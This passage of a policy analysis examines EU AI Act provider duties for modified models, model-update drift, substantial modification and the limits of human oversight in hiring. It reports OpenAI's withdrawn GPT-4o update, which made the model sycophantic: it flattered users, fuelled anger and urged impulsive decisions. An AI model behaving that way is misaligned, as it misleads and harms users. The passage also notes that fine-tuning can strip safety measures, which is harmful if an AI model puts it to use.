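*10²² ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) = 0.0005, or 0.05% of the threshold*

Even this is a substantial fine-tune, equivalent to about 3.3 billion tokens, or 3.3 million CVs at 1,000 tokens each. The firm would need about 6.7 billion CVs to reach the threshold.

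If the firm updates all the parameters, the size of the model cancels out of this comparison because both calculations include the same number of parameters. The test is then roughly whether the firm trained the model on a third as much material as its developer did. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would cover a company that trains a large model on a modest amount of data, but not one that completely reworks a small model.

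A modifier may not know how much computation the developer used, and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then substitute fixed figures:

| Original model | Substitute threshold | Share reached by a fine-tune of 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| Poses a systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² | 30% |

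These substitutes can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the ordinary threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the substitute. A company that fine-tuned this model with 10²³ operations would become a provider only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original training computation. Developers don't always publish this figure, so a modifier has good reason to ask for it. An estimate is enough if the modifier believes it is accurate to within 30%.

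The European Commission acknowledged in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion, which it described as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification does meet it has duties that depend on the original model. If that model poses no systemic risk, the company has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original does pose a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the company must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such extensive training will change the risks.

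### What the compute test leaves out

Writing instructions for a model or connecting it to a search engine does not alter its parameters, so these changes use no training computation, however much they affect the product. A software firm could give a model a detailed recruitment procedure, a database of past hires and the ability to email applicants without using any computation that counts towards the compute test.

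Some of the computation used to prepare for training counts. If the original model poses a systemic risk and the firm generates 100 artificial CVs but trains on only the best ten, it has to include the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out computation for testing and for failed experiments whose results it discards.

Computation is probably a reasonable guide to how much new ability a company has added through training, but a poor guide to whether it has weakened the model's safeguards. Partnership on AI has warned that customers can use fine-tuning to get around a model's safety measures. A company might do this with far less than a third of the original computation, and the change could significantly alter the model's systemic risk. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could presumably still treat the company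 as a provider, but it might never learn of a small fine-tune on downloaded weights.

When the software firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the European Commission decides case by case which of them modified the model. Control over the weights may be an important factor, which would make the developer more likely to count as the modifier, even though the firm chose the training examples.

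A company that modifies a model only for its own use may be exempt from a model provider's duties, unless the use affects people's rights or is essential to a product or service for others, or the model poses a systemic risk. A retailer that heavily retrained a model to screen its job applicants could hardly rely on this exemption, since rejecting applicants affects their rights.

Finally, a company can become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, including the use of its model in products sold there. If a software firm builds the model into a CV tool and sells the tool in the EU anyway, the Commission considers the firm the provider of the model. A small firm might not expect this, and would have to document training it had no part in. It should probably read the developer's territorial terms carefully before building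 on a model.

### A recruiting tool, an office assistant and an exam

Schnurr describes several uses of a chat system that its maker did not put on the market as high-risk. Across three of them, the result of the purpose test becomes less certain as the system moves further from the decision. Under the compute test, the model's developer remains the only model provider in all three, because none of the organisations trains the model.

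In the clearest case, a company licenses the chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and CVs into a carefully written prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under point (c), because it has changed the system's purpose to recruitment. That seems right, since the company designed the tool to filter applicants and can test how well it does so.

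The second company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it less clear whether these uses are close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system used in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's examples include sorting documents and reorganising information without assessing the particular case or affecting the final decision. The exception doesn't cover systems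 that profile people.

Putting every CV into the same format looks like reorganising information. A comparison that describes one applicant as having "stronger leadership experience" looks much more like an assessment, and may well amount to profiling. Summaries are harder to classify. If the assistant's summary of a CV omits that the applicant spent two years caring for her father, the recruiter sees only an unexplained gap, which may affect the result even though the assistant hasn't ranked anyone.

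It also matters who decided on the use. If the head of HR tells all recruiters to compare candidates with the assistant, the company has given it a new purpose in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. That is less obvious if one recruiter tries it on their own initiative. The Act defines purpose by what a provider communicates, which is awkward to apply to an employer that never communicated anything about the tool.

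Teachers at Schnurr's university use the system to draft assignments and exam questions from their course materials. They also use it to write sample solutions, which they refer to when marking students' answers by hand. The European Commission gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use, but here the system never processes students' answers.

Drafting questions therefore seems fairly safe to leave outside the high-risk rules, as long as teachers choose which ones to set. The sample solutions are closer to being high-risk, because if one is wrong and the teacher trusts it, every student who answered correctly loses marks. But a teacher who knows the subject can check one solution much more easily than a recruiter can check four hundred summaries, and forty students giving the same unexpected answer would strongly suggest that something is wrong. That makes it easier to regard the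 solution as preparation for the teacher's own assessment.

The maker's materials could change the answer in the second and third cases. If the maker promotes the assistant for "everything your organisation does" and excludes nothing, paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would make the maker the provider of a high-risk system. The employer and the university would then be deployers. They would still need to know whether a particular use is high-risk, because that determines what instructions and oversight they need.

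### Too many providers, or none

Schnurr's main objection to a low threshold is that it could turn many deployers into providers. People use general assistants for many kinds of work, some of which inevitably involves hiring, teaching or another listed field. If summarising one CV were enough, a company with thirty employees could have to carry out a conformity assessment for an assistant it bought to write emails. Schnurr thinks this could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risks.

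There is also a practical objection, which is that the employer can't see the training data or change the weights, and may have no right to the maker's help. It could produce the paperwork, but much of it would repeat what the maker had published. Many employers would probably ban the assistant in HR, and some recruiters would go on using it quietly, which would make their use harder to oversee.

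A high threshold, by contrast, may leave no one as the provider. Suppose the maker has clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, and the law treats the HR staff's comparisons as too minor to change the system's purpose. Then neither the maker nor the employer is the provider of a high-risk system, so nobody has to test the comparisons for bias or write instructions for checking them. The employer also has no deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer, since Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. The data protection rules against purely automated decisions wouldn't help much either, because a person makes the final choice.

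This objection seems the more serious of the two when the assistant evaluates people, but not when it only formats or translates documents. A sensible rule would therefore treat an employer as a provider if the assistant's output compares or judges individuals in a way that could influence the decision. An employer whose HR department routinely uses the assistant to compare candidates would be a provider, while one that uses it to standardise CVs would not. Whether summaries count would remain disputed.

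That line would still be hard to apply when use changes gradually. An HR department might start with summaries in January, add comparisons in March and rely on them for most shortlists by June, without anyone deciding to give the assistant a new purpose. Schnurr asks the AI Office to address such gradual changes in its guidance, along with agents that enter a high-risk field on their own. If duties begin only when management formally approves a use, an employer could avoid them by never asking what its recruiters do with the assistant.

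## Who checks the system again when the model underneath changes?

The CV tool can change even if the retailer keeps using it in the same way. Developers retire old models on published schedules. As Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, customers must then move to a newer version or lose access.

Suppose the software firm tested its tool in March and had to move it to a new model in September. The March results then apply to a version that nobody can use any more. The recruiter may not notice the change, because the tool's name, screen and instructions are the same.

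A developer can also change a model without renaming it, so even the software firm may not know there is something to test.

### An update that passed its tests

In the best-documented example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

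OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

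The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

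OpenAI caught this fault quickly, with feedback from very many users. A similar fault in a hiring tool might last much longer, because a recruiter could easily like a tool that confirms her first impression of a candidate. The update affected ChatGPT, so a software firm that had built its product on a fixed version of the model may have avoided it. An employer whose HR staff used ChatGPT directly would have received the new behaviour without notice.

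### Better on average, worse on some questions

Researchers have measured such changes since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of OpenAI's GPT models from different dates, task by task, and found that behaviour had changed between them. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are outdated and later studies look at individual questions rather than whole tasks.

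In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, changing only the model name in each request. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

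| Move | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

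Performance on some questions got worse in every row, even in the four where the average improved. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the models' labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, they found practically no reliable changes.

The drop in instruction-following on the second move shrinks to just 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that ignores surface formatting. A person reading the answers would hardly care about formatting, but a CV tool that needs a ranking in an exact format could fail. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar faults in a small manual trial of Anthropic's models. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

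Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so a smaller share of answers would probably change on easy, routine work. None of their questions involved CVs. But a model's answers are likely to be inconsistent for applicants near the cut-off for a shortlist, and a small change can decide whether a recruiter reads their applications.

The evidence for silent changes to a supposedly fixed version is thinner. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, in which the effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and the version were the same, and they regard a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the set-up could also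 produce exactly zero every time. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, though this might be ordinary variation between answers.

### Testing the tool again

A software firm can look for changes by running the same applications through the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of drift:

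*D = the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request*

Suppose the firm keeps 400 old applications for this purpose. Both versions shortlist 40 people, but the new version replaces 12 of the original 40. The result has therefore changed for 24 applicants, the 12 removed and the 12 added, so D is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%.

A drift of 6% isn't necessarily bad, because the new decisions might be better. The firm can check by reading the 24 applications whose outcomes changed. It should also run the old version twice, since some of the difference may be random. If those two runs differ on 2% of applications, about a third of the measured drift could be noise. *RADE* recommends adding fresh cases to the fixed set. The measure misses any change that leaves the outcome the same, such as a worse explanation for the same rejection.

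Testing only the applications most likely to go wrong would take less work, but nobody seems to have a dependable way to pick them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts, across updates, which individual test questions a model will do worse on. A signal that picked out the failures fairly well for one update of the open Qwen models did much worse for the next. Running each test only once is also risky. In earlier work on small open models, cited by Xu and Wu, single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results hadn't.

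All of this requires access to both versions at once, so a software firm needs its developer to give notice of a change and keep the old model running long enough for a comparison. It would be wise to put both commitments in the contract.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act does not require a complete new assessment after every update. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after a system is on the market, that meets two conditions:

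- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For hiring tools, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The software firm therefore normally rechecks the CV tool, and it also makes the first decision about whether a recheck is necessary.

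Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This helps the firm if it has redesigned one screen, but much less if it has switched to a new model, which could affect every ranking.

Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone other than the provider who makes the substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. The first provider then has the same duty to help as after a change of purpose, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

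Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that adjusts its rankings in response to recruiters' feedback would fit that description. Replacing the tool's underlying model would not, because that change doesn't result from the tool's own learning.

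The software firm could still argue that it had planned the replacement, and so rely on the general definition in Article 3(23). It is unclear how detailed the plan has to be. A firm that writes "we will move to newer models from time to time" has foreseen the change in the ordinary sense, but an authority can't tell from that sentence whether the new model is safe. Schnurr argues that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It seems reasonable to hold a planned replacement to the same limits and to set tests that the new model has to pass, though the Act doesn't clearly require such tests.

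This definition also matters for hiring tools sold before December 2027, which stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the developer retires the model inside an older tool, the replacement could therefore bring the tool under the rules. A tool built on downloaded weights could avoid this for much longer, which gives its maker a reason to keep an outdated model.

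### Retraining, new weights and a new model

Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial, and the retailer would become the provider, unless the original assessment anticipated all of them.

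In one example, a retailer's HR department regularly retrains the model behind its hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications. This looks like maintenance because the data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for yearly retraining and set limits on those shifts, a result within the limits shouldn't count as a substantial modification. Without such a plan, a retailer that made the tool noticeably worse for older applicants could become its provider, perhaps without realising it.

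The HR department might instead change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's controls and leaving the code and training data untouched. The vendor would find it hard to argue that it didn't foresee customers using those controls. But a vendor may offer settings it never tested. If the retailer doubles the weight on continuous employment, people who took time off to care for relatives could drop off the shortlist. It would probably be fairest to treat settings within the tested range as part of the original system, and to expect the vendor to block the rest.

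The retailer has the least influence over the last change, in which the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. Schnurr says that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or the exception for continued learning applies. If neither is true, there is a strong case that it is, because the Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the declared figure is now wrong. An improvement could also count, because a higher average may hide worse results for one group, as the tests on OpenAI's models suggest.

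When the developer changes the model behind the interface without any action by the vendor, a literal reading of Article 25(1)(b) makes the developer a third party that has modified a high-risk system. It could then become the provider of thousands of products it has never heard of. It seems more natural to leave the duty with the vendor, which chose to build on a model that another company can alter. But the vendor can't reassess a change it doesn't know about, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely leaves open how companies along the chain should notify one another of modifications.

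In June 2026, while the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, he called for it to publish lists of changes that do and don't qualify. His proposed categories include changes to human oversight arrangements. A vendor that removed the screen on which recruiters confirm each rejection would plainly be changing the system. The risk might rise just as much if the retailer halved the time recruiters have for each decision, but that is a staffing decision, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a change "to an AI system".

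Some companies also test an update by sending a random share of users to the new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With a hiring tool, two models could then rank applicants for the same job. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr thinks an authority might therefore treat such a trial as deployment of the modified system. Article 60 separately allows testing of high-risk systems on real people, under conditions such as registration and informed consent.

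Small changes can also add up. If a tool shortlists 20% of applicants with career gaps, and each of five updates lowers that rate by one percentage point, it ends up shortlisting 15%. A quarter of those who would have been shortlisted no longer are, though no single update looked serious. Schnurr would generally keep routine updates outside the rules, but suggests periodic reviews of whether several updates together amount to a substantial modification. These reviews would add to providers' costs, but for a tool whose model changes several times a year, they seem more useful than arguing about each update separately.

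### A hospital with four AI systems

Schnurr's hospital case shows how a permitted update can cause problems in systems that nobody has changed. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself, and the hospital's information system sends results from one to the next.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
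|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing from the other three |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during surgery | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating | The risk class from A, which sets how easily an alarm goes off |
| D | Helps allocate beds and decide on discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

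The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

Some invented figures show what could happen to an 82-year-old woman who needs an operation:

1. The old version of A put her risk of a major complication at 12%. The new version puts it at 7%, which is closer to the truth. The hospital classes anyone at 10% or above as high-risk, so she moves into the low-risk class.
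2. System B takes the lower rating into account and is less cautious about her anaesthetic.
3. After the operation, C applies its low-risk settings. It raises an alarm at 26 breaths a minute, whereas for a high-risk patient it would have done so at 22. Her breathing rises to 24, and no alarm goes off.
4. System D receives a low probability of deterioration from C and suggests giving her intensive care bed to someone else.

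The better estimate leads to worse care because the new version of A classes different patients as low-risk. C's vendor chose the looser setting by studying patients whom the *old* version had classed as low-risk. Few of them were in their eighties, and 24 breaths a minute may have been harmless for most of them.

The Act does not clearly address this problem. A's vendor made a change it was allowed to make. The software in systems B, C and D has not changed, so it is hard to say that anyone has modified them, but they may now be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors tested. Schnurr leaves open how to locate a substantial modification that arises only from the combination of systems, and how to divide responsibility for it.

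The hospital seems best placed to catch the problem, since it connected the systems and may be the only party that knows about all four. It could ask A's vendor for notice of each update, then run a few hundred past patients through both versions of A and count how often C's alarms change. This is the same comparison as for the CV tool, except that the hospital measures drift at the end of the chain. The hospital's duty to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative arguably also supports giving it this role. But it needs technical help from C's vendor to run the test and to correct the alarm settings afterwards.

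### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned updates to medical devices. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell an AI-enabled device. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

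The FDA reviews the predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), though some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

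For example, the maker of a tool that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it every year on new images from the same types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test images and to do no more than two percentage points worse for any group of patients. The FDA would know in advance what may change and what results the new version must achieve.

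The FDA's check is stronger than the one the EU's rules provide for hiring tools. Both systems reward a provider for planning ahead, but the FDA examines the plan before anyone relies on it. Under the EU's rules, the software firm would approve its own plan.

The approach suits a manufacturer that trains its own model. It works less well when the device contains a general model from another company, because the manufacturer can't describe changes that the developer hasn't announced and may not even have decided on. The manufacturer may also never learn what data went into the next version.

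The manufacturer could still plan its *response* to a new model. It would keep the device on a fixed version, run the agreed tests whenever a successor appears, and switch only if the successor passes. This could work well with downloaded weights, which nobody can withdraw. With a model behind an interface, the manufacturer would also need the developer to promise to keep the old version available long after releasing the new one. Otherwise, the old version might be withdrawn just after the new one failed its tests, and the only safe option would be to stop using the device. Even with such a promise, a regulator might reasonably hesitate to approve in advance a replacement that neither it nor the manufacturer has seen.

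The EU may come to rely more on product law for devices of this kind. In Osborne Clarke's text of the 2026 amendment, a new provision allows some of the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to give way where certain product safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The requirements that could give way include Article 25, but not the duty to monitor a system after sale.

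### Who holds the data for monitoring

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan.

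This duty applies whether or not an update was substantial, so it could catch faults the software firm missed before switching models. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, and with other devices and software, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page. In the hospital, that would give C's vendor a reason to watch for changes in A's risk scores.

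Deployers hold most of the useful data, though. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", but this wording doesn't oblige them to provide it. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The software firm can use those instructions to specify what it needs, such as a monthly count of the rankings that recruiters overrule. A retailer that sends nothing until it notices a serious problem might still believe it has done enough.

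Suppose recruiters normally move 5% of low-ranked applicants up the list, and one month the share rises to 11%. The retailer sees the increase but may put it down to an unusual vacancy. The software firm knows it changed models that month but has no record of what recruiters did outside the tool. The model's developer knows what changed in the model but has neither figure. The three companies would have to combine their usage logs and what else they know to connect the bad rankings with the update.

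The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* tracker lists post-market monitoring as in force since 2 August 2026, but providers of hiring tools can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply to them.

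A template could help by listing the same few figures for every deployer to report, including the model version in use on each date. But if recruiters accept nearly all of the tool's suggestions, the count of overruled rankings will stay low however bad the rankings become.

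## Can the person assigned to oversee the system do the job?

A recruiter who accepts nearly all of the CV tool's rankings may have checked them and agreed, had no time to check, or stopped looking months ago. The records look much the same in every case, so the retailer needs another way to find out whether she would catch an error.

The other companies in the chain depend on her too, because they leave ordinary errors to whoever is nearer the applicant.

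### What an overseer needs

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, summarise earlier work by Sterz and others, which sets out four conditions for effective oversight:

- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the system, and about what will happen if she intervenes.
- *Causal power*: she can actually change the output or stop the system.
- *Self-control*: she can direct her own actions, which fatigue or someone's threats can prevent.
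- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly. Poor working conditions can wear this down.

Most of the items on the list depend on having enough time, which the list doesn't mention. A recruiter with one afternoon to review four hundred CVs won't know enough about most of the applicants, however well she understands the tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, names time, authority and information as things people need to correct a system. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask for the same three things in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which is mainly about the limits of automated filters.

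An employer can also formally grant authority and discourage anyone from using it. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while companies' systems penalise that person. This could happen in the hiring example. If the recruiter overrules a ranking, she spends time on it and may have to explain herself, and if the candidate turns out badly, people will remember that it was her decision. Accepting a bad ranking is safer for her because she has followed the procedure.

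McClune also mentions that several contractors who graded a model's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had AI do the grading. This is only an anecdote, but repetitive checking seems likely to tempt other people to do the same.

### Automation bias

Even an overseer who has the time and wants to do well may rely too much on the machine. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error this bias causes. In an error of *commission*, a person follows bad advice, as when the recruiter rejects a good applicant because the tool ranked her low. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem, such as a forged certificate, because the machine didn't flag it.

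*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced the problem to how people divide limited attention. If that is right, reminding someone to be careful probably won't help much if they have a full day's work and a tool that is usually correct.

An older experiment shows how much wrong suggestions can reduce radiologists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against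 applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Still, expertise only partly protected the radiologists, even on a task they knew well.

### Doctors with a language model

More recent trials in medicine use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each doctor assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

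The trial mainly tested whether trained doctors notice bad advice, and they often missed it. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters less than usual that GPT-4o is now an old model.

Another trial had a much more encouraging result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models completed up to six cases each. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and both groups took about the same time per case.

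An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from giving doctors a model. The 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with a model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Both groups in the Pakistan trial received training, so that trial can't show how much training contributed to the later improvement. The doctors there also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve.

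These results are compatible with the result on planted errors. A study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. A model that is usually right will therefore raise average accuracy even if its users rarely catch its mistakes. Users' accuracy when the model is wrong is more relevant to oversight than their average accuracy.

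The trial in Pakistan also found that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some doctors must have ignored good advice, changed it for the worse or never asked for it. The same people can evidently trust a model too much on one case and too little on another.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the model's text. The trial didn't test whether they would notice an error.

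### Recruiters with a biased tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the CV tool. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and memberships of student or cultural groups signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers had checked that the work histories were of similar quality.

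Each participant was given four scenarios: one without AI, one with unbiased recommendations, and two with simulated recommendations that favoured one group, either moderately or severely. The researchers based the size of the moderate bias on tests of real language models. In the severe scenario, every recommendation went to the favoured group.

Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were biased towards either group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Their own judgement reduced the most extreme bias somewhat, but most of it remained. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by them.

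This is strong evidence that a recruiter who approves rankings one at a time does little to prevent discrimination. The participants' decisions were understandable, because the candidates were about equally good and each shortlist looked defensible by itself. The bias was visible only across many shortlists, so the retailer's head of hiring, who sees the quarterly totals, is more likely to notice it than the recruiter.

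In 2023, European Commission researchers found something similar with task-specific AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. One group had no AI, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a generic model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed the two models equally often.

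The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals sometimes overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

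Payment probably influenced these results, since the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. But real recruiters also have reasons to care more about performance than fairness, so the experiment may be realistic in this respect.

### Fluent answers and open-ended tasks

Foundation models probably make checking harder, though the evidence on this is thinner than the evidence for automation bias itself.

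Unlike a credit-scoring model, which produces a number, a language model can also give a persuasive explanation of its answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in fluent prose and as a bare score, then compare how often they accept it.

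A language model's mistakes are also less familiar. The loan officer could learn over the years that her model does badly with freelancers. A language model may summarise 200 CVs well and then attribute one applicant's degree to another, and its weak points can change when the developer updates it. People tend to look for the faults they already know. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants ran generic checks and felt confident while missing defects.

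Oversight of open-ended tasks is also harder to measure because an output may be neither right nor wrong. A lender can check whether a loan was repaid, but two good recruiters can disagree about whether a summary of someone's career is fair. The medical trials dealt with this by having experts score each answer against a detailed rubric. A retailer that wants to know how many bad summaries its recruiters catch would need a similar rubric, and would first have to agree on what a bad summary is.

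### Three hundred outputs a day

A reviewer has to catch errors without rejecting correct outputs. For example, she might review 300 outputs a day, of which 3% are wrong, and catch 60% of the errors but override 5% of the correct outputs.

*Wrong outputs: 300 × 0.03 = 9*

*Errors caught: 9 × 0.6 ≈ 5, so about 4 get through*

*Correct outputs overturned: 291 × 0.05 ≈ 15*

Without her, there would be 9 wrong results a day. With her there are about 18, made up of the errors she missed and the correct outputs she overturned. Only about a quarter of her overrides are justified. (This assumes that she corrects every error she catches, and that overturning a correct output always produces a wrong result.)

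The table changes these rates.

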